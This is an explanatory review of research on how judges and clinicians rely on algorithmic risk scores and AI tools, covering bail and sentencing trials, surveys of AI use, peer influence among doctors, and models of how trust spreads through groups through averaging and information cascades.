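Imai and colleagues ran a larger trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. In Utah, a judge makes the first decision about release without a hearing, using an online file that contains the charges and a sworn statement of a paragraph or two, almost always from the arresting officer. The judge can also search for the defendant's criminal history. The researchers randomized whether the judge saw each defendant's PSA.

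Nobody argues for or against release at this stage, so the score might matter more than in Dane County. The counts in the two papers imply these rates of agreement.

| Decision matches the PSA's recommendation | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, all cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Dane County, when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County, when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
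| Utah, all cases | 42% | 48% |
| Utah, when the PSA recommended release without bail | 20% | 28% |
| Utah, when the PSA did not recommend release without bail | 85% | 84% |

Utah's judges agreed with the PSA far less often than the Dane County judge did, yet the score changed decisions about as much in Utah (6 points) as in Dane County (5.6 points). With nearly 5,000 cases in each Utah group, a difference of 6 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Agreement was low in Utah because the judges were much harsher than the PSA. The PSA recommended release without bail for about two-thirds of defendants, while judges who had not seen the score ordered it for fewer than one in five.

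In Utah, almost all of the score's influence was toward leniency. When the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommended release, showing the score to the judge raised the chance of release from 20 to 28 percent. When the PSA did not recommend release, the judge was already likely to refuse it, and seeing the score made almost no difference.

### Why a recommendation can matter more than a prediction

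In a natural experiment, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. The rise in Utah from 20 to 28 percent is a similar relative increase, about 40 percent, but it covers every defendant whom the PSA recommended for release, not only those in marginal cases.

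Albright argues that a recommendation affects judges' decisions separately from the prediction behind it, and that the results are consistent with a change in how much judges stand to lose from certain decisions. One plausible explanation is that a judge, like a doctor who fears liability, can point to the recommendation if a defendant she released commits a crime. She may then follow it without believing that it is more accurate than her own judgment.

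### Which overrides are mistakes

To evaluate overrides, researchers need to know how the people a judge detained would have behaved if released. They can estimate this when cases are randomly assigned to judges. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to a strict judge, who detains 40, and another 100 to a lenient judge, who detains 20. The two groups should be alike, so about 20 of the people the strict judge detained probably resemble people the lenient judge released, whose later behavior is on record. Researchers can use such differences to estimate how many of a judge's detentions were unnecessary and whether following the algorithm would have done better.

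*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, used random assignment to evaluate bail judges' overrides of an algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues collected details from case reports that the algorithm had not used. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this barely predicted misconduct. The study covered only 62 judges, with about six in the better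 group, and Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive.

Judges sometimes know things that a score leaves out. Manchanda and colleagues read the records for a sample of the decisions that no simple rule could explain. In every case, the explanation was a mistake in the records, charges outside the county that were missing from the data, or details that the magistrate mentioned but that were not in the database. A judge who notices that the police record is wrong should override the score. But extra information can also distract her, as the out-of-state addresses show.

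Judges can also override scores differently for different groups of defendants, a pattern that a court's overall override rate would not show. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on a sentencing score in Virginia, where judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the score recommended. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, cites a similar finding from Kentucky, where judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

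Angelova and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA, but the studies concern different courts and algorithms, and one covers a single judge. The PSA's recommendation also depends on a county's tolerance for risk, so it can recommend bail unnecessarily in many cases even if its ranking of defendants is sound. A sensible override rate in one court may be far too high in another.

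### Why Pennsylvania judges ignored a sentencing tool

Judges may also ignore a tool because they learn almost nothing from it. In July 2020, Pennsylvania introduced the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which adds up points for facts such as age and prior convictions to estimate the risk of another conviction. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties, as well as probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and some called it "useless" or "a non-thing".

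Pruss attributes the tool's disuse to three organisational factors. The tool could only recommend that a judge seek more information, usually a presentence report on the defendant's background, and counties already had their own habits about when to order one. The commission had removed the tool's most controversial parts after years of public and internal criticism. Judges were also poorly informed about the tool. Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms doesn't explain the disuse, because even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked this particular tool.

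Removing features from the tool left judges with very little to follow or reject. An earlier version showed the defendant's score and where it fell among other offenders. The final version showed a small box that read "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. A judge who saw "Additional Information" couldn't tell from it whether the tool had rated the defendant as low or high risk.

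Algorithm aversion is therefore a poor description of what happened. Pruss tried to recruit 86 judges, but most did not give an interview, and she suspects that those who did were more familiar with risk assessment than average. Still, the commission's own analysis also found that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

### How the design of a trial may change what judges do

Judges may respond differently to a score that accompanies every case than to one that appears only now and then. Raji and Liu argue that this could distort the results of trials. They define a judge's responsiveness as the chance that she follows a recommendation that differs from what she would have decided alone. In the simplest version of their model:

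responsiveness = baseline + an amount that rises with the share of past cases that carried a score

The reasoning is that people like to decide consistently. A judge who sees a score in only half of her cases may ignore it in all of them to treat defendants alike. If every case came with a score, she might use it routinely.

In Dane County, the score appeared in about half of the cases and changed roughly 19 percent of the decisions in which the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it. If that percentage rose in direct proportion to the share of cases with a score, it would reach about 37 percent once every case had one. The score would then raise agreement between judge and score by about 11 percentage points instead of 5.6. Raji and Liu also describe a more extreme version, in which the judge ignores the score until the share of cases with one passes a threshold and then always follows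 it.

A full rollout could also have the opposite effect, making judges less responsive to the scores. Raji and Liu model judges who respond less as they see more high-risk predictions, because they can act on only a limited number, or as they see the algorithm make more mistakes. Judges who saw scores in more cases would see more of both these predictions and these mistakes. In a trial, a judge might also learn the score's pattern and apply it in cases where she can't see the score. Her decisions in the comparison group would then move toward the recommendations, and the trial would understate the score's influence.

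All of these possibilities undermine the usual analysis's assumption that showing a judge the score in one defendant's case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. Researchers could test this by giving different judges scores in a quarter, half or all of their cases, for example. The Dane County trial could not do this because it had only one judge. Raji and Liu base their argument on general findings in psychology and on simulations that use the trial's data, so nobody yet knows which of these effects, if any, is large in real courts.

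### Judges and generative AI

Many judges now use software that writes answers in ordinary language instead of producing a score. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, invited a random sample of 502 US federal judges to take a survey in December 2025, and 112 responded. The results were as follows:

| How often the judge used any listed AI tool for work | Share of respondents |
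|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

Legal research was the most common use, reported by 30 percent, followed by document review at 15.5 percent. Judges used tools built for legal work more than general chatbots such as ChatGPT. About a third permitted or encouraged their chambers staff to use AI, and 20.4 percent formally prohibited it. Judges who used AI more tended to have staff who used it more. Judges and staff may influence each other, or the pattern may just reflect the rules each judge sets.

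Jaitley and colleagues warn that judges with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to answer the survey, and that judges who use AI may have been reluctant to admit it. The survey also records whether judges use AI, not whether they defer to it. A judge who asks an AI tool for relevant cases every day but reads each one before relying on it defers less than a judge who copies its answer once a year.

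In the largest experiment so far, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and court rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. The third took the general course without JudgeGPT.

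Training specific to the tool increased its use fourfold compared with the general course. Districts where more judges received this training also resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with the median share of these judges resolved 6.3 percent more cases per year than it would have with none. Appeals fell slightly, and they found little evidence that the writing got worse.

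Training also led judges to use the assistant more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, which Mehmood and colleagues consider harder to check and more likely to produce invented answers. A court may therefore be able to limit over-reliance by steering judges toward tasks where mistakes are easy to spot. However, the trial mainly measured use, output, appeals and writing quality, none of which shows how often judges adopted a wrong answer. Appeals are a weak substitute because a losing party may miss the error too or lack the money to appeal.

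### Do judges show little automation bias?

In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance on risk scores. Judges often override the scores, which have had modest effects at most. Experiments with lay people also found modest effects. In one experiment the review describes, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. In Virginia, the sentencing score's influence shrank over time.

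Frequent overrides show that judges don't follow scores automatically, but they don't rule out automation bias. A judge might override a third of the recommendations and accept the rest without checking them. The Dane County and Utah trials recorded decisions, which don't show whether a judge checked the score. The Dane County result is also compatible with some over-reliance. Seeing the score changed the judge's decisions but didn't make them measurably more accurate, as would happen if the judge accepted some good recommendations and about as many bad ones.

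The main trial result also comes from one judge, and judges vary. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues found that similar cases got the same outcome about 76 percent of the time when the same magistrate decided them, but only about 55 percent when different magistrates did. Another judge in Dane County might have followed the PSA much more often or ignored it.

Judges also seem willing to defer to other sources of advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. They also cite experiments in which judges showed anchoring, meaning that their estimates shifted toward a number they had just seen. Judges' resistance to risk scores may therefore depend more on their opinion of the scores, or of the people who introduced them, than on a general habit of independent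 judgment.

Even if judges resist risk scores, they may not resist language models. A judge can form her own view of a defendant without the PSA, then compare it with the PSA's recommendation in a few seconds. But when she asks a language model to research the law, she may base her view on the material in its answer. To check that answer, she has to read the cases it cites and look for the ones it left out, which is much of the work she wanted the software to save her.

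## How a colleague's opinion changes a professional's use of AI

A judge who can't quickly check a language model's research, or a doctor who has used a new tool only a few times, can ask a colleague about it. Colleagues can affect a professional's use of AI in three ways. Their experience with a tool is evidence of how good it is (informational influence). They also form opinions of people who use AI, and if she cares about her standing, she may adjust her own use to suit them (reputational influence). Finally, if most of them use the same tool, she can more easily justify a decision that goes wrong (defensive influence).

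Information from a colleague changes how much a professional trusts the tool. Concern about reputation or about defending a decision can change how much they rely on it without changing their trust. Usage records may therefore look the same in a hospital where doctors use a tool because it has caught errors and in one where they use it because everyone else does. The evidence on all three kinds of influence comes mainly from clinicians, not judges.

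### Colleagues' experience as evidence

A doctor gains experience with AI software slowly. Kuang and colleagues counted 587 chest X-rays in about ten weeks of 2025 at a Singapore clinic where software sorts them. If the 31 doctors eligible for the study had shared these equally, each would have handled about 19, and the software would have classed about 6 of those as normal. That is too few for a doctor to learn how often the software misses something, so colleagues' cases provide valuable additional evidence.

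Kuang and colleagues interviewed 20 of these doctors, ten individually and ten in two focus groups. One said he would find the software more credible and want to use it more if the rest of the team found it useful. Another described a "herd effect" and said she might not use it if many others didn't. A third had heard that the software detected a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and that the patient then received care.

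A single success story is weak evidence, because even a poor tool produces some. Suppose a clinic sees 20 patients with a serious abnormality, and the tool has only a 1 in 10 chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches at least one of them is still

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

A tool that catches 9 in 10 cases will almost certainly produce a success story too, so hearing one hardly helps a doctor tell the two tools apart. She would learn much more from a colleague who also counted the misses and false alarms. Repeated stories can also mislead her, because three colleagues who mention the same patient may sound as if they are describing three successes.

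A colleague's decision not to use the software is just as hard to interpret. One of the Singapore doctors said it made little difference to him because he handled perhaps two X-rays a day among 40-odd patients. Another saw no need to change the way he worked. A newcomer who saw them ignore the software might conclude that it was inaccurate, though neither doctor gave that as a reason.

Colleagues may still be the best source on how a tool performs locally. Chupetlovska et al. interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, many of whom took colleagues' opinions into account. Eleven wanted evidence of performance, such as large trials or peer-reviewed papers, and 10 valued the involvement of clinicians, including local ones, in developing or testing a system. The radiologists also expected a system to work better on their patients if its developers had trained it on similar ones. A colleague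 who has tested the system on the hospital's own scans may be able to tell them whether it works well there, which a trial from another country can't establish.

Both studies rely on what doctors say about themselves. In the Singapore study, a physician conducted the interviews at the doctors' workplace, and the doctor who mentioned the herd effect did so in front of four colleagues. Doctors may play down their colleagues' influence to seem independent, or may not notice it.

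### What clinicians think of colleagues who use AI

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested how using AI affects a physician's reputation in a randomized experiment, reported in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*. In August and September 2024, they recruited clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals in Baltimore through a mailing list of about 4,000 people. The 276 who completed the survey included 178 physicians, 28 residents or fellows, and 60 physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

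Each participant read one of three versions of a story in which a physician assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug to lower blood sugar. The first version didn't mention AI. In the second, the physician used generative AI as the primary tool for making the decision. In the third, the physician used it as "an additional level of verification". The recommendation was the same in all three. The average ratings were as follows:

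| | No AI | AI as a check | AI as the primary tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1–7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience provided (1–5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

All the differences between versions were statistically significant. Presenting AI as a check repaired only part of the damage. For clinical skill, it recovered

(4.99 − 3.79) / (5.93 − 3.79) = 0.56

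or 56 percent of the loss. The same calculation gives 54 percent for competence and 46 percent for the healthcare experience.

The clinical skill score averaged participants' answers about the physician's management skills and about whether the new drug was appropriate. The two answers were closely correlated (0.86), so participants who rated the physician lower seem to have rated the recommendation lower too, even though it was the same in every version.

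The participants gave AI an average of 4.30 out of 7 for helping to ensure an accurate assessment, slightly above the midpoint, and 4.96 for a version customised for Johns Hopkins. A clinician can therefore think AI useful and still think less of a colleague who uses it. Yang and colleagues suggest that observers may credit the AI, rather than the physician, with a good decision. This explanation fits the ratings of skill and competence, which fell to just below the midpoint when AI was the primary tool, as they might if participants felt they could learn little from the case about the physician's own ability.

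The experiment can't show whether the penalty is specific to AI, because the physician didn't consult a colleague or a guideline in any version. Yang and colleagues cite research in which asking for any kind of advice could make people seem less competent. Participants may also have objected to deference rather than to AI, since a physician who uses AI as the primary tool may seem to have handed over the decision. That objection applies less to the physician who used AI only as a check, but that physician's ratings still fell by about a point on the seven-point scales.

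The penalty may be larger or smaller in other settings. Only about 7 percent of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and they judged a stranger in one routine case. A clinician who has worked with a colleague for years has much better evidence of that colleague's skill. Yang and colleagues also expect opinions to change as AI becomes more common in medicine.

The penalty may also depend on whether the professional asked for the AI's help. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 lay people imagine being patients having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. Participants watched a technician who worked without AI, worked with AI that monitored the scan automatically, or asked the AI for help. They rated the technician as most expert when the monitoring was automatic. Real patients and colleagues may judge differently, but the result suggests that hospitals could reduce the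 penalty by running the software on every case, as the Singapore clinic does, because nobody could then infer anything about an individual doctor from its use.

### How a penalty could hide AI use

A clinician who expects to lose standing by using AI has a reason not to mention it. Yang and colleagues did not measure concealment, so its effects have to be inferred. Suppose 12 of the 20 doctors in a department use AI, but 6 of them keep quiet about it. Their colleagues see only 6 users, so a doctor who wants to fit in will wrongly conclude that most of the department avoids AI. If she then hides her own use, the visible number falls further.

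Doctors who hide how they use AI could also mislead their colleagues about how common deference is. A doctor loses less standing by using AI as a check than by using it as the primary tool, so one who starts from the AI's answer has a reason to say that she only checked her own answer against it. New doctors in the department would then hear that everyone uses AI as a check, and would not learn how often their colleagues defer to it.

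Doctors who hide their use of AI to protect their reputations also can't warn colleagues about its mistakes without giving themselves away. The experiences that colleagues do share will come from doctors willing to be known as users, who may be unusually careful or enthusiastic, so those experiences can be less useful as evidence.

Concern for their reputation can also encourage doctors to use AI. Zhu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Practitioners' Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 16 people at a teaching hospital in Lanzhou, in western China, where such systems were barely in use. Doctors said they would quickly adopt the technology if the hospital provided it and their colleagues used it. They wanted colleagues and patients to see them as part of modern medicine. Doctors who feel this way might exaggerate how much they use AI instead of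 hiding it.

The results from Baltimore and Lanzhou are compatible. The clinicians in Baltimore judged one physician's use of AI, with no sign that it was normal practice, while the doctors in Lanzhou imagined a hospital where their colleagues already used it. The penalty may therefore shrink, or become a reward, as AI use spreads. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the ratings in the same hospital as AI became more common.

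### Widespread use as a defence

One of the Singapore doctors told Kuang and colleagues that a tool could help protect a doctor legally if it was widely used and recognised as being of a high standard, but that a process still on trial would be no help in a defence. He was describing how a doctor could justify a decision afterwards, which is a separate question from whether the software is right about a particular X-ray. A trusted colleague's private opinion may be excellent information, but a doctor defending a decision needs to point to a practice that others recognise, and that practice may protect her even if she privately doubts the tool.

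Another doctor in the study said that a widely used tool isn't necessarily correct, and that she would be the one who had to call the patient back and change the plan. Kuang and colleagues conclude that peers helped build confidence in the software but did not override doctors' sense that they were individually responsible. Half of the radiologists interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues similarly said that they would take full responsibility for an AI-related error. A doctor who expects to bear the blame alone has less to gain from knowing that others use the tool, though she might still mention that they do if a patient complained.

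The Singapore doctors also had a radiologist reading every X-ray. One doctor said that without this, all the responsibility would fall on the family doctor, which she considered unfair. The doctors' comfort with the software may therefore come as much from having the radiologists as from their colleagues' experience. If the clinic stopped sending every X-ray to a radiologist, doctors might rely on the software less, or care more about whether everyone else was using it.

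Interviews can't easily separate the three kinds of influence, because a doctor who says "everyone uses it" might mean that the tool must be good (informational), that she would look old-fashioned without it (reputational), or that nobody could blame her for using it (defensive). An experiment could separate them, because reputational influence should weaken when nobody else can see the doctor's decision, while informational influence should persist. Defensive influence should grow with the number of users, even if the doctor learns nothing about their results, and should be strongest where a mistake could lead to a complaint.

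### Surveys of social influence

Surveys reach more people than interviews, and several have measured "social influence" or "subjective norms", meaning a person's sense that people who matter to her support the use of a technology. Researchers then test whether respondents who report more support also report a stronger intention to use AI.

*Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Kritz, Holawatsch and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 physicians in Austria. *How physicians embrace AI* (Cicin and Gürkan, 2026) surveyed 414 physicians in Türkiye. *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions* (Al-Shahrani, Alharbi and Alqurashi, 2026) surveyed 119 healthcare workers and students. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 166 hospital staff and medical students in Lanzhou and also conducted interviews.

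| Survey | Social influence and intention to use AI | Related result |
|---|---|---|
| Kritz and colleagues, Austria | Positive link (coefficient 0.39, p = 0.01) | No link with the stated likelihood of future use (−0.03, p = 0.87) |
| Zhu and colleagues, western China | Positive link in a regression (odds ratio 3.17, p = 0.027) | Not significant in a simple comparison of averages (p = 0.056) |
| Al-Shahrani and colleagues, Saudi Arabia | No significant link (coefficient 0.123) | 78% agreed that colleagues' encouragement made them more willing to adopt AI |
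| Cicin and Gürkan, Türkiye | No significant direct link (coefficient −0.045, p = 0.20) | Positive link with trust in AI (0.237, p < 0.001) |

In Austria, physicians who thought their colleagues considered AI important had a stronger intention to use it, but did not think they were more likely to actually use it. One possible reason is that some wanted to use AI but had no access to it. Of the 21 non-users who answered the question, 17 said their workplace didn't have AI. The estimates are uncertain because the regressions used eight predictors and only 41 physicians.

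The positive result from Lanzhou is weak. Zhu and colleagues tested seven factors, and only social influence was statistically significant. Even if none of the seven mattered, and if the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30 percent. The range of plausible odds ratios was wide, from 1.1 to 8.8, partly because only 33 respondents did not intend to use AI. The regression table also lists intention, the outcome the researchers wanted to explain, among the predictors.

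The Saudi result is weak evidence either way. Al-Shahrani and colleagues measured intention by asking whether worries about AI replacing human experts reduced the respondent's willingness to use it. Agreement therefore indicates less willingness, yet they interpret the average score, which leans toward agreement, as cautious readiness. Respondents' claims that encouragement would sway them don't make up for this problem, because people can be wrong about what influences them.

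The Turkish survey was the largest. Physicians who felt more social support for AI trusted it more, and those who trusted it more had a stronger intention to use it. Cicin and Gürkan estimate this indirect effect by multiplying the two links:

0.237 × 0.141 ≈ 0.033

An increase of one standard deviation in perceived support would therefore go with an increase of about 0.03 standard deviations in intention. The indirect effect is statistically significant but very small.

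Colleagues may still influence physicians' intentions even when a study finds no direct link. In the Turkish data, the simple correlation between perceived support and intention was 0.354. It disappeared only when the model also accounted for other factors, including physicians' attitudes to AI and how useful they thought it was. But colleagues could affect intention by changing those views, and adjusting for the views removes that influence from the estimate. The Austrian and Saudi analyses have the same limitation, because they also adjust for the benefits that respondents saw in AI.

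### Why agreement among colleagues does not prove influence

Even a strong link between colleagues' views wouldn't prove that they influenced one another. Imagine two hospitals of equal size. One has a good AI tool, which 80 percent of its doctors use, and the other has a clumsy one, which 20 percent use. Every doctor decides alone. If we pick a user at random, there is an 80 percent chance that she works at the first hospital, so the chance that a random colleague of hers is also a user is

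0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

For a non-user, the same calculation gives 0.32. Users are more than twice as likely as non-users to have a colleague who uses AI, even though no colleague has influenced another. Managers who require or forbid a tool would create the same pattern.

Similar people also tend to end up together. Doctors who like new technology may choose the same hospitals and specialties, or seek one another out. Al-Shahrani and colleagues encouraged participants to share the survey with coworkers, which may have brought more like-minded people into the sample.

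A further weakness of the clinician surveys is that they relied on respondents to report what other people thought. A doctor who is keen on AI may assume that her colleagues agree. Each survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the colleagues' support came before the doctor's enthusiasm.

People's intention to use a technology is also a poor predictor of whether they will use it, especially when they have little experience of it. In Türkiye, 71 percent of the physicians said their institutions did not use AI. Many respondents there and in Lanzhou were therefore predicting how they would treat tools they had never used at work.

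Researchers could learn more by following the same colleagues over time to see whose use changes first, although a software update or a new manager could still change everyone's behaviour at once. To deal with this problem, a hospital could randomly assign new doctors to teams that use AI a lot or a little, or researchers could show a colleague's opinion of the tool to some doctors, chosen at random, and not to others.

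### When a colleague gives an opinion on the case

Colleagues can also affect a professional's reliance on AI by giving their own view of the case, even if they don't discuss the tool. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) examines whether people rely on AI more appropriately when they see a human peer's second opinion as well as the AI's recommendation.

The 100-case example of a doctor reading X-rays shows how much a second opinion could help. The doctor and the AI disagreed in 35 cases, and the AI was right in 25 of them. Suppose a colleague who is as accurate as the doctor, at 70 percent, reads the films without seeing either answer, and that the colleague's errors are unrelated to theirs. On average, the 35 disagreements would divide as follows:

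| The colleague agrees with | Cases | Cases in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 20.5 | 17.5 (85%) |
| The doctor | 14.5 | 7.5 (52%) |

If the colleague sides with the doctor against the AI, she should be much less sure the AI is right, but even then it is right slightly more often than not. If she always went with the majority, she would be right in 24.5 of the 35 cases, compared with 25 if she always followed the AI. A second opinion would improve her decisions only if the colleague were more accurate or the AI less so. If the colleague had already seen the AI's answer, their agreement with it would be even weaker evidence that it was right.

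A lone dissenter can have a large effect on how people respond to advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave participants advice from panels of AI systems in three tasks, varying the size of the panels and how much their members agreed. Strong agreement led to over-reliance, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. When the advisers disagreed widely, participants became confused and relied on the advice less appropriately. Small panels improved accuracy compared with a single AI, but larger ones did not improve it further.

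If human dissent works the same way, one colleague who questions the AI's answer in a case conference could make it easier for others to question it too. But the advisers in the experiment were all AI systems, and people may respond differently to a colleague they will have to work with again. A sceptical senior doctor might make others feel pressure to reject the AI's answer instead of freeing them to judge it for themselves.

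In a group discussion, AI can also influence people who don't trust it. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) describes an experiment in which human teams worked with an AI assistant that was either helpful or unhelpful. Teams trusted the unhelpful assistant less and regarded it as an outsider, but it still drew their attention to the parts of the task it mentioned and influenced their choice of words. The experiment measured attention and language, so it doesn't show that teams adopted the assistant's wrong answers.

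A similar process in a hospital could make an AI's suggestion look like a human opinion. If a doctor reads the AI's output and then raises the same diagnosis in a meeting, a colleague may treat the AI and the doctor as two independent sources. The group would then count one judgment twice, even if everyone said they distrusted the AI.

None of these three studies varied what a teammate said about the AI. An experiment could do this by keeping the AI's accuracy fixed, having a teammate express either trust or doubt in it, and recording participants' answers before and after they saw the AI's advice. If a teammate's praise led participants to accept more of the AI's corrections but also to give up more of their own right answers, it would have made them more deferential without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

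## Models of how trust in AI spreads through a group

An experiment can show how one colleague's remark changes one decision, but researchers mostly use mathematical models to work out what happens when everyone in a department influences everyone else for months. They start with assumptions about how people respond to one another and derive what the group will do. A model can show that a certain kind of influence would be enough to make a whole department stop checking an AI's answers, but not that real doctors influence one another that way.

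The models' results depend heavily on what colleagues learn from each other. They may hear how good others think the AI is, see whether others use it, or find out what happened when others used it.

### Averaging colleagues' opinions

In the simplest model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, people repeatedly average their opinions. Each person gives herself and each colleague a fixed weight, and her weights add up to 1. Her trust in the AI in the next round is then:

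new trust = sum of (weight she gives each person × that person's current trust)

Suppose a chief radiologist and three juniors each rate their trust in an AI tool from 0 to 1. The chief starts at 0.9 and the juniors at 0.5. When they revise their ratings, the chief gives her own opinion a weight of 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 among the juniors. Each junior gives 0.5 to her own opinion and 0.5 to the chief's.

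| Round | Chief's trust | Each junior's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Eventually | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The four settle at 0.83, although the average of their starting opinions was only 0.6. The reason is the chief's influence weight, which is the share of the group's eventual opinion that comes from her starting opinion. To calculate a person's influence weight, take the influence weight of everyone who listens to her (herself included), multiply each by the weight that listener gives her, and add up the results. If the chief's influence weight is w, the juniors' weights add up to 1 − w, so

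w = 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w)

which gives w = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The final opinion is therefore 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.5, which also happens to be about 0.83. If the chief had started at 0.5 and the juniors at 0.9, they would have settled at 0.57.

Much of the chief's influence comes from how little weight she gives her colleagues' opinions. If she weighted all four opinions equally, including her own, her influence weight would fall to 0.4, even if the juniors still gave her opinion a weight of one half.

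### When averaging leads to the right answer

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when a large group that averages opinions in this way ends up close to the truth. They assumed that each member starts with an independent opinion that contains some error but is right on average. They call a group "wise" if its shared opinion gets ever closer to the truth as the group grows, and they proved that this happens if and only if the most influential member's weight shrinks toward zero, because individual errors then cancel out.

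The chief's department fails this test at any size. With 300 juniors who had the same habits, her influence weight would still be 0.83, so any error in her first impression would remain in the department's shared opinion.

Influence is easier to calculate when attention is mutual and everyone gives their contacts equal weight. A member's influence weight is then her number of contacts divided by the sum of all members' contact counts. In a department of 100 where one doctor has 30 contacts and the rest have 6 each, that doctor's weight is 30/624, or about 5 percent. This is five times each colleague's weight but far less than the chief's.

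A small group can do as much damage as one chief. Golub and Jackson prove that a society can't be wise if everyone in it keeps giving some minimum weight, even indirectly, to the opinions of a group that stays small as the society grows. They also show that how fast people agree has nothing to do with whether they are right, so a department's quick consensus about a new tool is no evidence that the department is right.

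Their result also requires independent errors. If all the doctors in a department formed their first impression at the same sales demonstration, averaging their opinions would preserve any errors they picked up there. Many doctors may also have no opinion of a new tool. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) finds that when only some members start with information, the group's eventual opinion may reflect only a fraction of what those members knew.

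Colleagues in a real department may also never reach agreement by averaging their opinions, because staff leave and software changes. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) shows that the conditions for a group to stay wise after a limited number of rounds differ from those for it to be wise once everyone agrees.

### Copying colleagues' decisions

Doctors often see whether colleagues use a tool without hearing why. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that even rational people may ignore their own information in that situation. An information cascade begins when the earlier decisions a person has seen outweigh her own information, so she makes the same choice whatever that information is.

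Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a tool that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has tried it briefly and formed an impression with a 70 percent chance of being right. Each also sees what earlier doctors decided, but not their impressions. A doctor who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own impression.

If the first two doctors adopt the tool, the third can infer that both had good impressions of it. Even if her own impression is bad, it cancels only one of theirs, and the tool is still 70 percent likely to be good, so she adopts it. The fourth doctor learns nothing from the third's choice, because the third would have adopted the tool whatever her own impression. The fourth therefore also adopts it regardless of her own impression, as does everyone after her.

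If the tool is bad, the chance that the first two doctors both adopt it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the chance that both reject it is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they disagree, their decisions cancel out and the next two doctors are in the same position as the first two. The chance that the department eventually settles on the bad tool is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16

A department of 100 doctors would almost never make this mistake if they pooled their impressions, but in the cascade all 100 may make the same decision based on the impressions of just two.

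For the same reason, a cascade is easy to break. If a published trial found that the tool performed poorly, and that result was only as informative as one doctor's impression, the next doctor with a bad impression would find the evidence evenly balanced and reject the tool. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) lists this fragility among the main findings of later theoretical work, along with poor use of the group's information and inaccurate decisions.

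Less careful reasoners might treat every colleague's decision as separate evidence, even when most were copied from others. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) analyses people who make this mistake and finds that they learn less well when they can see more of their predecessors' choices. In the paper's experiment, seeing others' choices improved participants' accuracy twice as much in sparse networks as in dense ones. A doctor who sees what everyone in the hospital decides may therefore learn less than one who sees only a few colleagues' decisions.

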